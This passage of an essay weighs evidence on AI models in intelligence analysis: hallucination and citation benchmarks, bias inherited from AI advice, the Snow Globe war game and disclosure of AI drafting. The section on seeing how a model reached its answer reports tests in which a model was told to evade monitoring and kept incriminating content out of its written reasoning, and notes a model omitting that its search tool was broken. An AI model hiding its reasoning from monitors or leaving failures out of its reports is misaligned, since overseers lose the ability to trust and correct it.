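Recent tests only partly bear him out. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese and found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 controlled hallucination best. But there is a great deal of Chinese text to train on. A harder test draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that across 12 languages, 12.1 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's answers were wrong and 55.2 percent were "unsure", which leaves about a third right. The model still had gaps in its knowledge, but where it lacked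 the right answer it usually answered "unsure" instead of giving a wrong one.

An agency can fill some of the gaps by giving its own foreign-language reporting to the model. That may not remove a slant, such as a tendency to describe a border dispute the way an American newspaper would, and neither test measures slant.

### Invented citations and real ones

Brown also warned in 2024 that models invent facts, quotations and citations. His example was a lawyer who asked a chatbot for help with a brief and got court rulings that did not exist. Brown says the model was producing likely text, not lying.

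Models of that time often invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 invented 47 percent of the computer science titles it gave, and a small Llama 2 model invented 77 percent. Specialists still miss invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies about 300 papers containing them at computational linguistics conferences. One of the invented references has a row of Xs in place of its identification number.

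Web search has since made invented references much rarer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, put questions on law, research, medicine and coding to models, with two follow-ups each, and for all but coding checked claims against the full text of the cited source. On the research questions, these were the shares of claims that failed:

| Model | Reference wrong or invented | Content not supported by source |
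|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Most of the remaining errors are therefore claims that cite a real source that does not support them. These are harder to catch because the reader has to read the source. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check just over 120 claims by hand, which took around ten hours, or about five minutes a claim. Checking at that rate is a serious burden for an analyst who was hoping to save time.

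According to Aigazine, OpenAI found that only 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, whereas the same model with search had an average hallucination rate of 38.2 percent in *HalluHard*. OpenAI used prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while *HalluHard* uses deliberately difficult questions, and a true statement fails if the cited source does not support it. An analyst's work is closer to *HalluHard*, since much of it concerns obscure facts that need a source. Fan and colleagues also found that models were more likely to decline questions about fictitious things than about real but little-known ones.

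Those models are now a year old. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged a mistake. It also reports that Astra was ten times less likely to omit from its answer that its search tool was broken. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, so it is hard to say what the improvement would mean for an agency.

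A test that gives the model a document is closer to an analyst's work. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models for a figure that the document did not contain. Claude Fable 5 never invented one, while GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one 98.1 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 81.4 percent of the time. The latest model is not necessarily the most reliable, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than the earlier Fable 5. Brown's broader worry about false statements still applies, but his objection to invented citations is largely out of date for the best models when they can search or work from supplied files.

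### Seeing how a model reached its answer

Citations partly meet Gleeson's demand for explainability. An analyst can now open the document behind a claim, but a citation does not show how the model weighed that document against others or what it left out.

Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is not a dependable substitute for the missing explanation. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary work. But Directive 203 arguably requires analysts to describe a model's methods, and an analyst who relied on the written reasoning to do so could not be sure that it was accurate.

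A cruder check, which does not rely on the model's explanation of its answer, is to remove everything from one source, ask the question again several times, and see whether the answer changes. A computer could do this overnight for 40 sources, which would be tedious for a person. If the judgement no longer holds without one agent's reports, the analyst knows to check that agent's reliability first.

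## How AI changes the analyst's reasoning, and what the trials showed

An analyst who has checked every citation in a model's answer may still be working on the wrong question. Pfaff's June 2026 research note is about the stage before that checking, when the analyst decides what the problem is and which explanations are worth testing.

### Pfaff's argument

Pfaff starts from Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking is spread over people, instruments, documents and surroundings. Analysis fits that description well, since analysts question each other, coordinate drafts and argue. In Pfaff's account, earlier technology such as sensors and computers mostly delivered more data faster, and people still did the reasoning. A generative model also produces hypotheses, abstractions and narratives, which are parts of the reasoning.

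Suppose the analyst who covers Farlandia asks a model why the prime minister's husband is moving money abroad, and it offers three explanations: he fears prosecution, he expects a coup, or he is evading tax. If the true explanation is a fourth, the model has misled her without stating any conclusion, however carefully she weighs the three. A colleague could mislead her in the same way, but Pfaff argues that a model enters her reasoning repeatedly, more consistently and on a larger scale than any colleague could, so its influence builds up over many judgements. Her role shifts from interpreting the evidence to judging the model's interpretation of it.

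CIA officials describe the division of labour with less concern. According to ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026), Larry Taxson, an executive on the agency's digital side, wants AI to triage, sort and find patterns so that officers have more time for judgement. If Pfaff is right, this draws the line between AI's work and the officer's in the wrong place, because sorting the morning's cables largely determines which ones the analyst will think about.

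Her claim that generative AI is the "first cognitive technology" is hard to reconcile with Hutchins, whose theory came from studying navigation on ships, where crews already relied on charts and instruments for part of their thinking. Her argument also doesn't depend on her claim that AI cannot think, since even a badly designed form can affect how a person frames a problem.

She expects several harms. Fluent text sounds authoritative, so analysts may give it too much weight, and they may pass on an explanation that nobody really understands. Models may pull everyone towards mainstream interpretations, when the standards ask for dissent and alternatives. Junior analysts who take their questions to a model have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach judgement. Busy analysts may simply accept what they get. She makes five recommendations:

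- Mark which contributions came from AI and which from people, and describe the prompts.
- Enforce dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
- Use several models alongside human judgement, so that analysts do not all converge on one answer.
- Train analysts in the limits of AI, including its biases and overconfidence.
- Keep audit logs and hold after-action reviews, to find out when AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

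*Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for all-source analysts, supports the fourth recommendation with its complaint that most analysts get little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them.

Pfaff reports no experiment and describes no assessment that went wrong in the way she fears. Her source on over-reliance is a 2010 review of automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine's work less because it is usually right. Brown had made a similar argument in 2024 and supported it with two experiments. One of them does not quite show what he says it does, so both are worth reading in the original.

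### Recruiters with a good tool and a worse one

Brown writes that the first study found that people with a high-quality AI became lazy and careless over time. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates above a certain level of mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's real score. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with a tool that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or almost always, and told them which they had. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

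Dell’Acqua predicted the outcome with a small mathematical model. The tool gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a sets its precision (at a = 1 the score is worthless). If half the candidates are suitable, the probability that a candidate with score s is suitable is

P = sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)

The recruiter can accept the tool's verdict or pay a cost C, in effort, to find out the truth. Checking is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C. With C at 0.2, the formula gives these results:

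| Tool right on its own | Cases the recruiter checks | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 88% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

As the tool improves from useless to fairly good, the recruiter's checking declines faster than the tool's errors do, so the final decisions get worse. Only a very good tool makes up for the loss. Dell'Acqua reaches this result by assuming, for simplicity, that a recruiter who checks is always right, but in the experiment, recruiters without AI were right 72 percent of the time.

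These are the results, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

| Group | Decisions right | Seconds per application | Followed the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 | n/a |
| 75% tool | 75.4% | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% tool | 74.4% | 18.8 | 74% |
| Near-perfect tool | 84.8% | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, and the evidence for this difference is strong. The one-percentage-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the weaker tool's users scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

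These figures do not support Brown's "over time", because accuracy did not fall between the first and second halves of the task in any group. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular and stronger version of the claim from the business professor Ethan Mollick, who wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI became less skilled in their own judgement and made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. The recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI, though not by a reliable margin. Dell'Acqua never took the tool away to see whether their own judgement had suffered.

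Collins's subtitle asks whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. On this task it would have been, because a recruiter who blindly followed the tool that was right 85 percent of the time would have beaten the people who used it by more than ten points. Their overrides must have introduced more errors than they corrected, so the study is at least as much about people wrongly overruling a machine as about inattention. Still, an agency can't simply conclude that analysts should defer, because it seldom knows whether its model is right 85 percent of the time or 60.

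*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), published in *Organization Science*, provides better evidence for Brown's worry. It describes a 2023 experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data, which is normal in intelligence work. Mollick, a co-author, reports that consultants solved it 84 percent of the time without AI and only 60 to 70 percent of the time with it. The result doesn't show how often a model fails in this way, because the researchers chose the task so that the AI would get it wrong.

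### Bias that outlasts the tool

The second study Brown discussed worried him more, and it holds up better. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people images of invented tissue samples, each made of 2,500 cells in two colours. A majority of one particular colour meant the patient had a fictitious disease. Above each image was a label, supposedly from an AI, which was always wrong on one type of image, with a 40/60 split, and right on the rest. The mistake was easy to see, and people working without the labels misjudged those images only about 6 percent of the time.

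In the second of three experiments, with 199 online volunteers, people with the AI misjudged 35 percent of these images. After the researchers switched the AI off, this group still misjudged 18 percent, compared with 5 percent for people who had never had it. They also leaned towards the AI's error on new images with an even split, where no answer was correct.

The third experiment tested a plausible remedy, which was to let people work alone first. It failed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, then tried another, a general warning at the start that AI can make errors and be biased. The table gives the share of misjudged images, counting only the type that the AI always got wrong:

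| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 2023: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026: with AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| 2026: warned, with AI, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| 2026: alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

In this experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, although it had roughly halved errors in the previous experiment. Once the AI was off, the warned group no longer differed reliably from people who had never used the AI, but it did not differ reliably from the unwarned group either. The case for warnings is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 2026 paper also reports that telling people how often the AI is wrong works better than telling them how often it is right. An agency could copy this at no cost.

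These results raise doubts about Pfaff's fourth recommendation, because knowing that a model makes mistakes is evidently not enough to stop people from following it. In the 2023 experiment where working alone first did not help, about 81 percent of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, and many followed it anyway.

The test conditions were far from those of intelligence analysis, however. The participants were students and online volunteers with little at stake, and they were tested for lasting bias in the same session. Nobody has shown that an analyst who uses a model with an American slant on a border dispute would still have that slant a month later. She would also find the slant harder to notice, because she couldn't check the model's answers by counting cells, as the participants could.

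The best recent evidence that people lose skill over months of using AI comes from medicine, and no comparable figures exist for analysts. Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 on four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall. The fall is still what one would expect if doctors had stopped looking as hard, and it appeared within months among experienced doctors.

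### The Snow Globe war game

The intelligence agencies' own published trial is much smaller. It used Snow Globe, a platform that In-Q-Tel Labs built for war games, in which people play out decisions in an invented crisis. Language models can advise the players, act as allies or adversaries, and make up new events during the game. The December 2025 article in the CIA journal describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked with AI assistants and each other on a response to a geopolitical scenario.

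The team had first run a play-test with Mistral 7B, a small model it could host on its own machines. Players treated their assistants like a search engine, asked about current events, and grew frustrated because the model's knowledge stopped in 2022. The team had also tried to tailor an assistant to each player's stated wishes, but the assistants all behaved much alike. For the April game, it switched to OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o, wrote a user guide with sample prompts, and offered six ready-made personas: Pacifist, Aggressor, Tactician, Strategist, Detail Oriented and Big Picture.

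Players used the assistants to orient themselves, look up facts, have concepts explained, compare courses of action, organise information and draft recommendations. In the survey afterwards, they rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. All respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said it had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and the same share said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered.

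Three-quarters of six is 4.5, so not all six people can have answered. The most likely number of respondents is four, because no other number up to six allows both an exact three-quarters and an average of 4.25 from whole-number ratings. If so, the finding about new courses of action rests on three people. The finding also doesn't show whether those courses were any good.

An assistant that seems accurate may not be. The scenario used fictionalised countries, so many of the assistants' statements could not be checked against facts. The team considers a model's tendency to invent things useful in war games, and calls it "hallucination with purpose". That is reasonable for a game, but invention is a serious fault in analytic work, so the game is a poor test of how well a model would do that work.

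The article reports no comparison group either, so it is unclear whether six people without assistants would have produced a worse plan. War games can include such a group, as *Algorithmic Stability* shows. This paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes crisis games from early 2023 that the organisers ran as a randomised controlled trial, varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI. According to US Air Force figures reported by Breaking Defense, AI tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster in a Las Vegas game. The figures are self-reported, but they measure performance, whereas Snow Globe's survey measured how participants felt about the work.

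Two of the team's informal observations are more informative than the survey. In testing, Mistral 7B kept drifting towards diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned persona should have favoured something else, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. This is close to what Pfaff fears, because the choice of model narrowed the options on offer, and a player who saw only one model's advice would have had no way of knowing. It also supports her third recommendation, to use several models.

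One of the six players had much more experience writing prompts than the rest. That player varied the requests more, worked harder to refine the answers, and was the only one to ask the assistant for its sources and reasoning. The team takes this as a sign that training will change how officers use AI, but one player is weak evidence for that. It is more telling that the other five never asked for a source, even though the game was about intelligence work.

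### Malphurs's rewrite of Becker

In a different kind of experiment, Malphurs gave a frontier model Becker's 1960 article on the computer and asked it to comment on how the debate over computers resembles today's debate over AI, to rewrite the article with "AI" in place of "computer" and as few other changes as possible, and to compare the two versions.

Much of Becker's 1960 article still makes sense when rewritten to be about AI, including his warning that computers are not "glamorous Aladdin's lamps" and his pages on retraining, staff anxiety and running old and new systems in parallel. His scheme for matching incoming cables to analysts' profiles resembles a modern alerting service. The passages on hardware become absurd. His statement that the machine does not think was a plain description in 1960, but applied to AI it is one side of a current debate. Becker also remarked that smooth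 machine translation might be many years off, which now seems to Malphurs too slow a forecast. That is unfair to Becker, because he was right about the computers of his day and the remark is wrong only in its rewritten form.

Malphurs concludes that many of the hardest questions concern the institution more than the machine. His word swap in Becker's text is weak support for this, because he tried only one replacement. Becker's advice on training and reorganisation might read just as well with "email" or "the photocopier" in it. If so, the exercise shows that advice about office change stays relevant for a long time. Malphurs concedes that similar reactions from institutions don't make the technologies the same, and he lists what is new, including that analysts can now try a system without a programmer and that adversaries also have the technology.

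He also used the model to help write the article, and his assessment of its drafting is more useful than the swap. It compared texts, identified themes and produced a serviceable first draft quickly and well. Left alone, it made everything sound "slightly more complete than it really was". It generalised where he wanted specifics, wrote balanced sentences where the thought needed blunter ones, and tended to sound authoritative instead of expressing uncertainty. This is one writer's experience with one unnamed model, but each of those habits would damage an intelligence assessment. Directive 203 requires analysts to state their uncertainty, so if a draft leaves it out, someone who knows it was there has to restore it.

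### Marking the machine's part

The CIA journal printed Malphurs's article directly before Pfaff's, under a shared heading. Pfaff says analysts should separate AI contributions from human ones and describe their prompts, and Malphurs's account of how he wrote his article is a good test of that rule.

He comes fairly close to meeting it, and he discloses more than most authors do. A box in the article lists the three opening requests and explains that he had the model write a first draft about the experiment. He then revised the draft with the model's help, including its title, the order of its argument and the rhythm of its sentences, before closely reviewing and editing it by hand. A closing statement repeats that he used AI as a drafting aid.

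But he does not name the model, so nobody could repeat the exercise with the same one. He describes the prompts without quoting them and does not identify any passage as the model's. He also does not print the rewritten Becker, so readers cannot check what survived the rewrite. The Snow Globe article is more exact on one small point, since an endnote gives the model, GPT-4o, and the date for its AI-generated definition of human-AI teaming.

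Marking passages might not have helped much anyway, because after many rounds of revision a single sentence can contain work by both the model and the person. Pfaff's own theory suggests looking at an earlier stage of the work. According to Malphurs, the opening exercise, in which the model commented on the two debates, "produced the core insights for this piece". The closing statement says that the argument and the selection of evidence are his own. Both statements can be true, since he designed the experiment and decided what to keep. But before he drafted anything, the model had supplied an interpretation of Becker, and a reader who saw only the closing statement would not know that.

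A reviewer would therefore learn more from a record of the order of events than from coloured sentences. The Farlandia analyst could write down her own explanations for the missing money before she asks the model for any, and save them with a timestamp. A reviewer could then see which hypotheses came from her, which came from the model, and which of hers disappeared. The tissue experiments give some reason for caution, because working alone first did not protect people. However, the participants had practised on other images and had not first committed to an answer on the image they were judging. An agency could settle whether commitment helps by testing 40 analysts in an afternoon.
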